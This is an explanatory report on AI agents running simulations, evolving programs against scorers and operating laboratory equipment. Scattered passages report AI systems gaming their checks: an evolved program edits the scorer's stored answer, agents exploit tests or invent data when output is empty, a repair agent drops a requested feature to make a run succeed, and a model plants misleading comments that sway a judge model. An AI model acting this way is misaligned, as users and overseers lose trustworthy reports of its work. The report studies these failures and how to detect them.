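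Fluid dynamics has the most detailed benchmarks, largely built around OpenFOAM, a free program for simulating the flow of liquids and gases. *CFDLLMBench* (2025) reported that Foam-Agent, a specialized system running on Claude Sonnet 3.5, succeeded on 34% of basic tasks and 25% of advanced ones. *Towards LLM-enabled autonomous combustion research* (January 2026) reported a success rate of 43.8% on the advanced tasks, or 7 of 16 cases.

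These rates depend heavily on how success is defined. In *EasyFoam*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted a simulation as successful only if it ran to completion, met numerical requirements such as stability, and produced quantities such as drag or flow rate that satisfied the task's criteria. They tested four systems, including their own, on the 126 existing FoamBench tasks and on 100 harder ones they wrote. All four systems used the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

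| System | FoamBench: completed | FoamBench: acceptable | Harder tasks: completed | Harder tasks: acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaOpenFOAM 2.0 | 28.6% | 4.8% | 8% | 0% |
| Foam-Agent | 59.5% | 4.0% | 27% | 0% |
| ChatCFD | 34.9% | 16.7% | 13% | 0% |
| EasyFoam | 97.6% | 41.3% | 72% | 6% |

Foam-Agent completed more simulations than ChatCFD but produced far fewer acceptable ones, so ranking them by completed runs would have put them in the wrong order. EasyFoam did best on every measure, though its own developers scored the tests, and over half of its completed FoamBench runs were still unacceptable. On the harder tasks, 56 of its simulations met the numerical requirements but missed the criteria for the physical quantities. In 51 of these, it produced the requested quantities, but at least one did not match the reference closely enough. The other three systems scored zero on the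 harder tasks, even with double the permitted error.

Yin and colleagues say that even an acceptable result is not guaranteed to be physically correct. The reference values come from another OpenFOAM simulation that the researchers set up, so if OpenFOAM's turbulence model were wrong for some flow, the two simulations could match each other but not wind tunnel measurements.

Specialized systems may also be losing their advantage over ordinary coding agents. On 63 of the FoamBench tasks, EasyFoam produced acceptable results 36.5% of the time without its specialist instructions and repair procedure, compared with 55.6% for the full version. Even the 36.5% rate is well above the rates for the three other systems, although this subset appears easier than the full benchmark.

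Ho and colleagues had agents write scripts for LAMMPS, a molecular dynamics program that computes how atoms and molecules move. A language model scored the scripts on nine tasks. An agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 4.56 out of 10 without the add-ons and 7.78 with them, while an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 6.33 and 6.89. The scripts were almost always complete, so the scores depended mainly on whether the values in them were right. These scores give only a rough idea of how reliable such scripts are, because there were just nine tasks, each run once and graded by a model.

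Quantum chemistry computes energies and reactions from the behaviour of electrons. Argonne National Laboratory's ChemGraph accepts a problem in plain language, such as finding the conditions for burning methane efficiently, and breaks it down into calculations for existing chemistry software, according to AZoM's *ChemGraph Brings AI Agents to Automate Complex Chemistry Workflows*. For standard calculations, *El Agente Potente* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) restricts the language model to planning and leaves the calculation and validation to fixed Python code. Instead of full quantum calculations, that system mostly uses machine-learned potentials, which are models trained to predict the forces between atoms. They come close to quantum accuracy with far less computation. The system's benchmarks cover reproducibility and running cost, but neither measures how often its answers are correct, since a system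 can reproduce the same wrong energy every time.

### Errors that produce no error message

A simulation can finish normally and still give a believable wrong answer, which is harder to notice than a crash. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from molecular dynamics, in which a program advances the atoms in small steps of time. If the user requests 2 femtoseconds per step and the agent sets 1, the simulation is slower but still valid. At 10 femtoseconds it crashes immediately. At 3 it finishes normally with corrupted physics, which Park and colleagues call a silent error.

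Silent errors often start with a wrong boundary condition, a value or rule imposed at the edge of the simulated region. In *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026), a researcher with no experience of such simulations used GPT and Claude to model graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, growing from methane in a heated tube. GPT set the speed of the gas at the inlet to 14.6 metres per second instead of the correct 3.45. The simulation still ran, and nobody noticed the error for 13 more prompts.

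Both assistants also wrote a wrong equation for the flow of methane through the tube. Let ρ be the gas density, u its velocity and Y the fraction of its mass that is methane. The flow term should be

∇·(ρuY)

where ∇· measures how much more flows out of a small region than into it. The assistants left out the density and used ∇·(uY). Suppose that methane is evenly mixed and nothing reacts. In a steady flow, the correct term is then Y∇·(ρu) = 0, since as much gas leaves each region as enters it. But the gas heats up from 300 to 1,273 kelvin and expands about fourfold, so ∇·u is not zero. It reaches about 100 per second, and the wrong term removes methane that no reaction has used. In the extreme case about 73% of the methane vanished, in a pattern that looked just like real surface chemistry.

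A simple test for this error is to switch off the reaction and see whether methane still disappears. This repeats the basic experiment with a change whose correct result is known in advance. Chiang and He built the model in six stages and set such a test for each one before starting it. They rightly did not count the assistant's explanations as evidence. When graphene covered the surface about 200 times too fast, the assistant defended successive wrong results with sophisticated physical arguments through three revisions. Giving the assistants instructions drawn from the research literature cut the number of prompts in the last stage by 91% for GPT and 64% for Claude, but did not eliminate either kind of error. The study involved only one researcher and one reactor, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often.

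Another common problem is that a simulation has not converged, meaning its answer would still change with more iterations, a finer grid or a longer run. A solver can exit normally even when this is the case. In one FoamBench task described by Yin and colleagues, the instructions called for 500 iterations, but the solver exited normally after 145 because the agent had carried over a stopping rule from a tutorial. In another task, the imbalance between heat flowing in and out was 1.6% when calculated from samples taken every 50 seconds and 0.6% from samples taken every second, so part of the apparent error came from sampling too rarely. The usual check is to repeat the run with a finer grid or a smaller time step and see whether the answer changes.

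A simulation can also correctly solve equations that don't apply to the system being studied. Simulators with fitted parameters are most reliable near the conditions used for the fitting, and machine-learned potentials are most reliable near their training data. A user would need to know whether the recommended cooling rate above 5.25 °C per hour lies within the crystallization model's tested range. In Yang and colleagues' epidemic example, the benefit of closing schools may depend on assumptions about who meets whom that fit one city but not another. They propose changing such assumptions as well as the numbers to see whether the recommendation still holds.

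Automatic repair adds the risk that the agent will solve a different problem from the one the user posed. According to *Reliability by Architecture* (2026), an agent trying to fix a failed run may remove the feature that caused the failure, even though the user asked for that feature, and the run then succeeds without it. Agents are also poor at noticing suspicious output. *PRBench* (2026) describes an electrodynamics task in which the agent's scripts finished without an error but produced no output. In such cases, agents typically accepted the result or, at worst, made up data.

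A simulator's answer can be trusted only to the extent that someone has checked two things. The first is whether the program solved its equations correctly. Good tests of this are rerunning it on a finer grid, checking that mass is conserved, and trying cases with known solutions. An agent can run most of these tests itself if the harness requires them. The second is whether the equations describe the real system under the conditions in question, and checking that requires measurements.

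### Will AI replace conventional simulators?

Some people in the field expect AI systems to eventually do without today's simulators, either by writing better ones or by reasoning directly from the laws of physics. Corin Wagen, in *Tool Use and "AI Scientists"*, reports hearing this view mostly in conversation. People who hold it often cite the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise.

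Some evidence supports this view. Machine-learned potentials already replace computationally demanding quantum calculations in many simulations. Wagen himself notes that Claude can predict the signals a molecule produces in nuclear magnetic resonance, a standard laboratory technique, about as accurately as two widely used commercial programs. A model that can write code can also write a simulator for a problem that existing software handles badly.

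Wagen thinks agents will keep calling dedicated simulators indefinitely, though he acknowledges a bias because he works on simulation tools at the chemistry software company Rowan. He first argues that the tools contain expertise an agent would otherwise have to work out afresh. To simulate a drug molecule bound to a protein, someone has to add missing hydrogen atoms, choose equations for the forces and decide how long to let the system settle. Current models can often solve each of these problems, but doing so every time uses tokens and attention that a long project needs elsewhere.

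He also argues that simulators need less computing for routine calculations, that they check the model's reasoning from outside, and that a list of tool calls shows scientists what an agent did. The first argument seems safe for small calculations, such as the 12-digit multiplication. It applies less well to a quantum calculation that takes days, where a trained model may need less computing.

A simulator's most important contribution to trust is an outside check on an agent's predictions. Wagen gives the example of an agent that predicts a molecule will fit into a pocket on a protein. A docking program, which computes how the two might fit together, can show that the molecule is too big. He adds that docking is poor at predicting how strongly a molecule binds, so the same program would be a misleading check on binding strength.

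When an agent writes its own simulator, the simulator is less independent of the agent's reasoning, because the same misunderstanding can affect both. In a small example from the graphene study, the assistant wrote the faulty equations and then defended them. Established programs have usually been compared with experiments for years, and a new one would need the same before anyone should rely on it.

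The two sides disagree less than they seem to, however. An agent that used a machine-learned potential, or a program that an AI system wrote from scratch, would still be calling a simulator, because it would still answer "what if" questions by computing how atoms move. Many of the failures in the fluid-dynamics benchmarks would also remain with better simulators. The agents and the reference runs used the same version of OpenFOAM, so their answers differed largely because of the choice of physical conditions, mesh and settings. An AI system with its own simulator would still have to make those choices.

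## How do AI systems find new results by running and scoring programs?

A language model can search for new results by writing many programs, running them and keeping those that score best. The model can be wrong most of the time, but the method depends on the scorer, the program that grades each result, to filter out its bad ideas.

The search runs as a loop:

1. Put one or more simple programs in a pool and score them.
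2. Pick a program from the pool, usually one with a high score. Show the model its code and score, and ask for an altered version.
3. Run the new program with a time limit.
4. Have the scorer check that the result obeys the rules of the problem and give it a number.
5. Keep the program if it scores well enough, and return to step 2 until the time or money runs out.

Suppose a print shop has two printers and five jobs, which take 3, 2, 3, 2 and 2 hours in order of arrival. The score is the number of hours until the last job is finished, so lower is better. The starting program assigns jobs to the two printers in turn. The first printer gets 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 hours of work and the second gets 4, so the score is 8.

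| Round | What the model changes | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each job goes to the printer that will be free first | 7 hours | Keep |
| 2 | A rewritten loop, which stops one job too early | 5 hours, but only four jobs printed | Reject |
| 3 | The schedule from round 1, then trial swaps between the printers | 6 hours | Keep |

In round 3, swapping a 3-hour job for a 2-hour job leaves each printer with six hours of work. No schedule can finish sooner, because the two printers have 12 hours of work between them.

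Searching for programs can help even when the goal is a schedule or a packing. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, point out that many elegant mathematical objects have short descriptions as code. A program can also do the searching itself. In their usual set-up, each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow call to the model can therefore start a search that tests millions of candidates with little compute.

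### From Melvin to AlphaEvolve

This kind of loop is older than today's language models. In 2014, Mario Krenn and his fellow doctoral students at the University of Vienna had spent months at a blackboard looking for a way to observe a particular quantum state, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* Krenn then wrote Melvin, a program that arranged virtual beam splitters, mirrors and other optical parts at random. It calculated the quantum state each arrangement would produce and compared it with criteria Krenn had set. Melvin could also save a successful arrangement and use it as a single part in later attempts.

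*Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2015) describes a search through about 10¹⁵ possible arrangements. In roughly 150 hours on a notebook computer, the algorithm Melvin found 51 experiments that would produce different kinds of entanglement, a quantum link between particles. On another problem, Melvin failed to find one of the target operations in 250 hours when it couldn't save useful parts for reuse, but found it within 90 minutes on average when it could.

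One of Melvin's results looked impossible to Krenn. He had allowed two pairs of photons, each with three linked states, so he expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement, but Melvin found an arrangement with 10. Krenn says in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that he needed days of discussion with his supervisor to understand why. The arrangement made it impossible to tell which of two crystals had produced the photons, and this added a possibility that he had not counted. Melvin had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn didn't know and that physicists had never connected with entanglement.

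The design for the blackboard problem worked in the laboratory four years later. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) credits Melvin's approach with a dozen new experiments in several laboratories. Robert Fickler, who worked on the project, told Quanta Magazine that he thought the advance was more in speed than in insight, and that the group could have found the design too but didn't.

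Melvin's proposals were largely random. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, used a language model to propose short programs instead. Its best-known result concerns the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. The model wrote only a function that gave each point a priority. Fixed code then built a set from the priorities, and the scorer checked it.

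Researchers still contributed to the discovery. They noticed that one high-scoring program treated certain points alike, so they restricted the search to sets with that symmetry. This led to the largest improvement in the problem's lower bound in 20 years.

AlphaEvolve followed in 2025. It can alter files of hundreds of lines, compared with 10 to 20 lines for FunSearch, and needs thousands of model outputs instead of millions. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 of 54 sizes of matrix multiplication and improved on it for 14. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The record for this general kind of method had been 49 since 1969.

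Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known solution to most of them, improved several and fell short on others. They concluded that it excels at finding results that were within reach but that nobody had taken the time to look for, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. Other groups have since built open versions, including *CodeEvolve* (2025), which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

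### Results in 2026

In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2026) used AlphaEvolve to raise the lower bounds on nine Ramsey numbers. The Ramsey number R(r, s) is the smallest number of party guests that guarantees either r people who all know each other or s people who are all strangers. A single example of a party with n guests and neither group proves that R(r, s) is at least n + 1. Some of the bounds rose by only 1, such as R(3, 18), which went from 99 to 100. The largest increase was for R(4, 19), from 213 to 219.

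These results are convincing because Nagda and colleagues published the examples, so anyone can check them without trusting AlphaEvolve. The results are also broad, whereas earlier researchers typically designed a separate search method for each handful of cases. However, the programs that AlphaEvolve wrote for one case did not seem to work on others. For two of the smallest cases, it reproduced known answers from the language model's memory.

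The most prominent problem was the matrix multiplication exponent ω. For large n, the fastest possible method multiplies two n × n matrices in roughly n^ω steps, but nobody knows the exact value of ω. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) lowered the upper bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177 and certified the result themselves. About 60% of the improvement came from a new optimization method designed by people, and the other 40% came from AlphaEvolve's refinements of that method. The gain matters more to theorists than to programmers, because even at n = 1,000,000 it changes n^ω by only about 0.2%.

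Such searches can be cheap. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) studies how many connections a two-sided network can have without containing a forbidden pattern. It determined three values exactly and gave lower bounds for 41 more cases. Each case cost less than $30 and took minutes to run.

A similar claim about circle packing is weaker than it looks. The problem is to fit a given number of circles into a square while maximizing the sum of their radii. Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, reported ten new records for $27.72 in calls to Claude Fable 5.1, and Packomania, the database that keeps the records, accepted them. But according to Sander's own log, the simple starting program beat all ten old records before Claude changed it, and accounted for about three quarters of the total gain. So the old records were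 probably weak, especially since the system failed to beat the records for 26 and 32 circles, which other program-search groups also use as tests.

Claude's changes improved the packings further, but the gains soon shrank. The first five rounds cost $4.96 and raised the total score by 0.57, while the next nine cost $22.76 and raised it by 0.02.

### How much does the loop contribute?

It is unclear from the circle-packing log whether these systems need an elaborate loop. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simpler methods on nine mathematical problems. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. One simple method asked the model for many separate programs and kept the best, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other showed the model randomly selected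 earlier programs that had run without errors, regardless of score, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

How people formulated the problem mattered more than the search method. On one problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all three methods improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so the search covered a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482.

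The loop may still be useful despite these results. On a problem about arranging spheres in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve had reached 593, while none of the $20 runs got beyond 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert advice, so it's unclear how much of that difference came from its search method. But the comparison suggests that these discoveries owe much to the model's first ideas and to the people who set up the problem. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months on this set-up, finding hidden constraints and scoring rules that guided it to valid solutions.

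### What makes a good scorer?

A scorer has to be fast and cheap to run because the loop calls it so many times. If a search tests 5,000 programs for 100 seconds each, the tests take about six days on one processor, or seven hours on 20. If each test took a week of laboratory work, running all 5,000 one after another would take about 96 years.

The score should also reward partial progress. A scorer that only reported whether a graph broke the Ramsey record would give almost every program the same grade. Nagda and colleagues therefore had each program return a valid graph and a larger one that could still contain forbidden groups. The score was

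S = c·v + ½ · max(0, 1 − k/E)

where v is the number of points in the valid graph, and c is 1 below the record, 2 at the record and 4 above it. In the larger graph, k is the number of forbidden groups, and E is the number expected in a random graph of that size. The second term rewards programs that come close to a larger valid graph. It can never exceed ½, so it can't outweigh even one extra point in a valid graph.

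Accurate scoring matters more here than in ordinary testing, because the loop picks the program with the highest of many scores. If 1,000 equally good programs receive slightly random scores, the winner is the one whose score was raised most by chance. Gideoni and colleagues saw this with programs that combined several model calls to solve competition problems. The searches scored each program on only three runs, and the winners did worse on new problems than a simple majority vote.

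*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists algorithms, proofs, code, compilers and benchmarks as areas that suit this method. Even in mathematics, the method works for only some questions. One example can prove a lower bound on a Ramsey number, but an upper bound requires a proof that no larger example exists. Quantum optics suits the method because physicists can calculate what standard optical parts do to light.

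Pushmeet Kohli of Google also reports better error correction in DNA sequencing and more accurate disaster predictions, and says AlphaEvolve has shown the potential to stabilize power grids in simulations. These are the company's own claims, and the power-grid result is only as reliable as the simulator. In much of chemistry, biology and social science, only a slow experiment can score a candidate accurately. A fast simulator may have errors, and the search will then find programs that score well because of them.

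### High scores from a flawed scorer

In the print-shop example, the program that skipped a job finished in five hours. If the scorer had not counted the jobs, that program would have won, and the model would have written variations of it in later rounds. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one such program can take over the whole pool, because the loop keeps choosing high scorers as the basis for new programs. This is called exploiting the scorer, and the model need not intend to deceive, since the loop selects for high scores however they arise.

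Programs are especially prone to this because they can affect the computer that tests them. Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, told Dharna and colleagues that one evolved program had made the task easier by changing the stored correct answer that the scorer used for comparison. Other flaws are purely mathematical. If a function must never be negative but the scorer checks it at only 1,000 points, the search may find a function that dips below zero between those points. Georgiev and colleagues encountered such loopholes with AlphaEvolve.

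One defence is to test the winning program on cases the search never used, known as held-out tests. These catch programs that have memorized the visible answers, but they can miss the same flaws as the original scorer. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents programming problems whose tests were easy to exploit. Held-out tests only minimally improved detection of exploits, while a language model judge was highly effective in clear cases.

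A model judge can be misled, however. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills they required. The first model added comments listing skills the code didn't use, and the second included those skills in its labels. The researchers solved this by hiding the comments from the second model.

Formal proof gives much stronger assurance. For one problem in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, a second Google system called Deep Think wrote a proof, and a third, AlphaProof, translated that proof into a form Lean could check. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so Georgiev and colleagues checked it by hand. The formal statement can still misstate the problem, and a proof about a simulator's equations wouldn't show that the equations describe the real world.

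Independent re-running is easier and works well for constructions. In *Large solution-free sets via combinatorial degenerations* (2026), for example, the mathematicians used AlphaEvolve for their searches but verified every computer-generated example themselves. A second check helps less if it uses the same faulty simulator or leaves out the same rule, and it doesn't explain why a result holds. In *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), mathematicians describe leaving AlphaEvolve running overnight and getting a program that performed much better than any they had found before. They didn't understand why it worked, so they had to "decompile" it into something with human meaning.

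## Can AI systems run laboratory experiments?

AI systems can run some laboratory experiments from planning to measurement if machines can carry out the steps and a person has chosen the goal. By late 2026, agents had tuned lasers, designed tens of thousands of protein-making reactions, and stored a sentence in DNA and read it back. People still supplied the materials, fixed the equipment and decided whether to believe the results.

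Real experiments supply measurements that a simulator can't, but they are harder to repeat than a computer run because each one uses up materials.

### From a goal to the next experiment

Suppose a biologist wants to know at what temperature an enzyme works fastest. In a laboratory run by an agent, the work goes through six steps:

1. A person states the goal and what counts as success.
2. The agent writes a protocol, a procedure with amounts, temperatures and times.
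3. The agent or an ordinary program translates the protocol into commands for particular instruments.
4. Robots move the liquids and samples. People load the materials and clear jams.
5. An instrument returns a measurement, such as the brightness of each sample.
6. The agent compares the results and chooses the next temperatures to try, which makes this a closed loop.

The third step is harder than it sounds, because instruments that do the same job take different commands. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiment-as-Code Labs*, give the example of centrifuges, some of which expect a speed and others a force. The two are related by

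F = 1.118 × 10⁻⁵ · r · N²

where F is the force as a multiple of gravity, r the radius of the rotor in centimetres and N the speed in revolutions per minute. A protocol that calls for 2,000 times gravity needs about 4,230 revolutions per minute on a 10-centimetre rotor. The same speed on a 15-centimetre rotor gives 3,000 times gravity, and the centrifuge would run without reporting an error.

At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, a scientist and an engineer can spend weeks preparing an experiment for a robot called Big Kahuna, according to PNNL (2026). The laboratory built AutoLabs, a set of AI agents, to translate experiments into instructions for the robot.

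Yang and colleagues want scientists and agents to describe only the experiment, in a file that contains no commands for particular devices. A program then checks the file against the instruments' abilities and current state, schedules the work and produces the commands. The idea comes from cloud computing, where engineers describe the system they want and software sets it up. A failed experiment is usually harder to restart than a cloud program, though, because it may have used up the reagent or contaminated a sample. Yang and colleagues have tried the approach on a conductivity experiment in a battery laboratory at the University of Michigan.

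A convincing protocol is weak evidence that an agent can run an experiment. Jiang et al. (2026) built ProtoPilot, tested the whole conversion from a biological aim to device code on 294 tasks derived from 98 expert protocols, and also ran real experiments. Even correct code can't prevent every failure. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists contamination, sample mix-ups and gradual drift among the faults that can spoil a sound plan, sometimes without any error message.

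### Robot scientists before language models

Closed-loop laboratory experiments are older than language models. King and colleagues first described Adam, a "robot scientist" for yeast genetics, in 2004. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), Adam stored competing hypotheses in formal logic, each with a probability. It chose experiments that could distinguish between them, ran the experiments with robots and updated the probabilities. If two hypotheses predicted the same growth rate for a yeast strain, measuring that strain's growth would not help Adam choose between them.

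Its successor Eve, reported in 2015, searched for drugs. It used earlier results to decide which compounds to test next, instead of testing them all. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* credits Eve with identifying an anticancer compound that might also work against malaria.

Coscientist, which Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2023, used language models to plan chemistry experiments and run them on automated equipment. Adam needed its background knowledge written in formal logic, but a language model can work from ordinary research papers and instrument manuals. That makes it easier to move an agent to a new field, although the agent still needs a way to operate that field's instruments.

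### The Model Hardware Standard

In August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a shared way for agents to operate physical devices. Anthropic began developing it with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia Research Campus. The company says MHS cuts the time needed to connect a laboratory's devices from weeks or months to hours or minutes.

The central part is a driver, a program that translates between a computer and a device. It reduces the device's functions to simple commands that either read a value or write one. An exchange with an incubator might look like this in simplified notation:

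```
read  incubator.temperature         -> 22.0
write incubator.temperature = 37.0  -> accepted
write incubator.temperature = 370   -> refused, limit 60
```

The driver also produces a reference file for each device, listing what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. The file can include facts that aren't in the code, such as the weight of a robot arm. Users write this information in ordinary language or give it to an agent that interviews them about their equipment.

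MHS enforces the limits where the software meets the hardware, so a model can't override them by requesting 370 °C. But the limits depend on what people and manufacturers entered, and they can't catch a mistake within the permitted range. If the model sets the incubator to 47 °C instead of 37 °C, the device accepts the command, but the error may ruin the experiment.

An agent can control devices by making tool calls through MCP, typing commands at a command line, or writing code files that call the drivers. MCP connects the model to tools in general, while MHS gives the devices behind those tools a common set of commands.

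An agent can run adjustments faster by writing a script than by choosing each one itself. If a model needs five seconds to read each result and choose the next adjustment, 1,000 adjustments take about 83 minutes. A script that needs a millisecond for each takes one second, if the device can respond that fast. A fixed script also follows the same rules every time, so engineers can read and test it before relying on it.

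In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude adjusted a laser, used a camera to see how the beam moved, and repeated this until it could predict the effect. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command. The script needed no further reasoning from Claude, but a script can't work out how to handle events its author didn't plan for.

### How Claude learned to recover a laser

The most detailed MHS pilot comes from QuEra, a company whose quantum computers control atoms with lasers that have to stay at exact frequencies. After a disturbance, a laser can settle at a neighbouring frequency and look stable, so a recovery procedure has to check the wavelength before it reports success. An expert usually needs 5 to 10 minutes to recover the laser, and has sometimes had to drive to the laboratory at night to do it.

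According to QuEra (2026), four specialists spent two to three weeks writing a script to recover a laser, but it handled only the faults they had thought to list. The company then gave the problem to Claude on a test system with about $700,000 of equipment. Claude proposed a recovery method, tried it on the laser, read the instruments and revised its code, often overnight.

QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) reports 700 timed trials of the resulting script, 100 for each of seven kinds of fault. The script received no information about what had gone wrong. It returned the laser to the right frequency 695 times, or 99.3%. Recovery took between 0.9 and 5.4 seconds for most faults and roughly 10 to 14 seconds for the hardest. QuEra attributes all five failures to one condition in the test rig. The script did not report success in any of them.

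The trials show that the script is much faster than an expert. They don't show that it succeeds more often, because QuEra gives no success rate for experts or for the earlier script. Claude's script is also fixed, so it too could fail on a fault unlike those it was built for. During the pilot, the laser lost its frequency 43 times without anyone causing it, and the system recovered every time. Recovering from unplanned faults is reassuring, but 43 successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%.

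Claude also tuned 12 settings that determine how steadily the laser holds its frequency. After about 12,500 trials, it had cut the remaining noise to a fifth. The laser had been losing its lock 1.6 times an hour. With the new settings, it didn't lose its lock in a test of about 19 hours.

A search this long could have found settings that only looked good on the instrument used to score them, so QuEra measured the result with a separate instrument that Claude could not influence. Claude's settings matched a specialist's over most of the range and removed a noise peak that the specialist had missed. The separate measurement is stronger evidence than the score from the search, though QuEra made both measurements.

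In the pilot, QuEra's engineers set the scope, reviewed every step and decided what would count as proof. A laser specialist stopped Claude more than once from pursuing an idea that looked right but was wrong. The recovery script now runs without an operator or a model, but the tuning still needs Claude.

The biotechnology company Genentech used MHS to automate a standard test of protein concentration, which involves a liquid-handling robot, a robotic arm and a plate reader (an instrument that measures many small samples at once). Some samples foamed and caused errors, which Claude treated as software bugs until researchers pointed out that the cause was physical.

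An agent can easily mistake foam for a coding error because foam shows up only as a failed step or an unexpected number, which faulty code can also produce. Code is also what a language model is best at fixing, but rewriting it would not have removed the foam. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's physical reasoning still requires expert oversight.

Other partners report saving time. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, for example, ran dose-response tests about three times faster than before. Anthropic's summaries of these pilots mostly omit the trial counts needed to judge how reliable the systems were.

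### Cheaper protein from GPT-5 and a robotic laboratory

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which sells laboratory automation, tested a larger closed loop. They wanted to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, in which scientists make proteins with the contents of broken-open cells instead of living cells. The mixture has many ingredients that affect one another, so there are far too many possible recipes to test.

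In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of experiments over six months. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, designed plates with 384 small wells. A program checked that each design used available ingredients and permitted volumes, and Ginkgo's robots in Boston mixed and incubated the reactions. The reactions produced a fluorescent protein, so brightness showed how much each recipe had made. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notebook entries about them and designed the next plates. In total, it designed 480 plates with 29,527 different recipes.

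The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the best published method, from a 2025 study by Olsen and colleagues. The cost per gram is

cost per gram = cost per litre of reaction ÷ grams of protein per litre

The older method cost $1,676 per litre and made 2.4 grams per litre. The new recipe made 3.04 grams per litre, at an implied cost of about $1,283. The 40% saving per gram comes from a 23% lower cost per litre and a 27% higher yield.

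GPT-5 produced only part of that saving. Cell extract and DNA make up more than 90% of the older method's cost, and the new reactions used less of both (25% extract instead of 30%, and 5 nanomolar DNA instead of 8.7). But the standard set-up fixed these amounts, and GPT-5 varied the other ingredients. Based on the published prices, those other ingredients account for about $65 of the roughly $390 saved per litre. GPT-5's more important contribution may have been to find mixtures that still gave a high yield with less extract and DNA.

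Even the increase in yield had several possible causes. After the third round, Ginkgo's staff improved the extract and changed the DNA design. For the next round, they also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools, more detailed measurements and the study by Olsen and colleagues. Results improved sharply, but nobody can tell how much each change contributed because they were all made at once. A fair test would have compared GPT-5 with a conventional optimization program using the same materials and number of plates.

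The comparison with the older method has weaknesses too. Smith and colleagues took the older method's cost and yield from its publication instead of making both recipes side by side. The $422 figure comes from a follow-up test in 2-millilitre tubes, which they describe as manual. In the small wells where the robots had searched, the same recipe made 0.29 grams of protein per litre, compared with an estimated 0.25 for the older method. Another new recipe reached 0.72 in those wells, but its results varied widely. When the team used one of the recipes to make 12 other proteins, only six were visible in a standard gel test.

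GPT-5 showed some chemical judgement. Before it had access to the study by Olsen and colleagues, it suggested several cheap ingredients that were important in that study's method, including ribose and potassium phosphate. In the first round, it also detected that identical reactions were giving very different yields. Staff then changed some of the stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately.

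Only two of the 480 plates had serious design errors. On one, GPT-5 changed a fixed volume to make room for more ingredients. On the other, it divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanolitres to microlitres, which left wells with only glucose and ribose in place of the standard mixture. The low error rate reflects the checking program as well as GPT-5, because the team generated twice as many designs as it needed and discarded those that failed the check.

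People also wrote all the robot protocols, bought the new ingredients, prepared the extract and loaded the machines. Smith and colleagues chose not to let GPT-5 write the protocols so it would focus on the biology.

### Writing a sentence into DNA

*An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoDNA, a system built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that divides laboratory work among six AI agents. Four search the literature, plan procedures, suggest improvements and track reagents. The other two write the instrument code and run it.

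Like MHS, AutoDNA reduces each instrument to a few described functions. A thermal cycler, which heats and cools samples, has one to set the temperature and another to start. With these descriptions, the agents wrote working code for a nucleic acid test, whereas without them they produced only an outline that no instrument could run. With the descriptions, they also determined that the tubes needed lids during heating and added a missing liquid transfer, without which the instruments would have tested empty wells. On eight samples, the system identified the same positives as a person doing the test by hand.

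A harder task was to build DNA one letter at a time with an enzyme. A user asked for the highest yield first, then the shortest time. Over five rounds of changes, the agents tried another washing solution, added a detergent, raised several concentrations and finally shortened the reaction. The average yield per letter rose from 93.0% to 98.0%, then fell to 97.8% after the last change, so the agents stopped.

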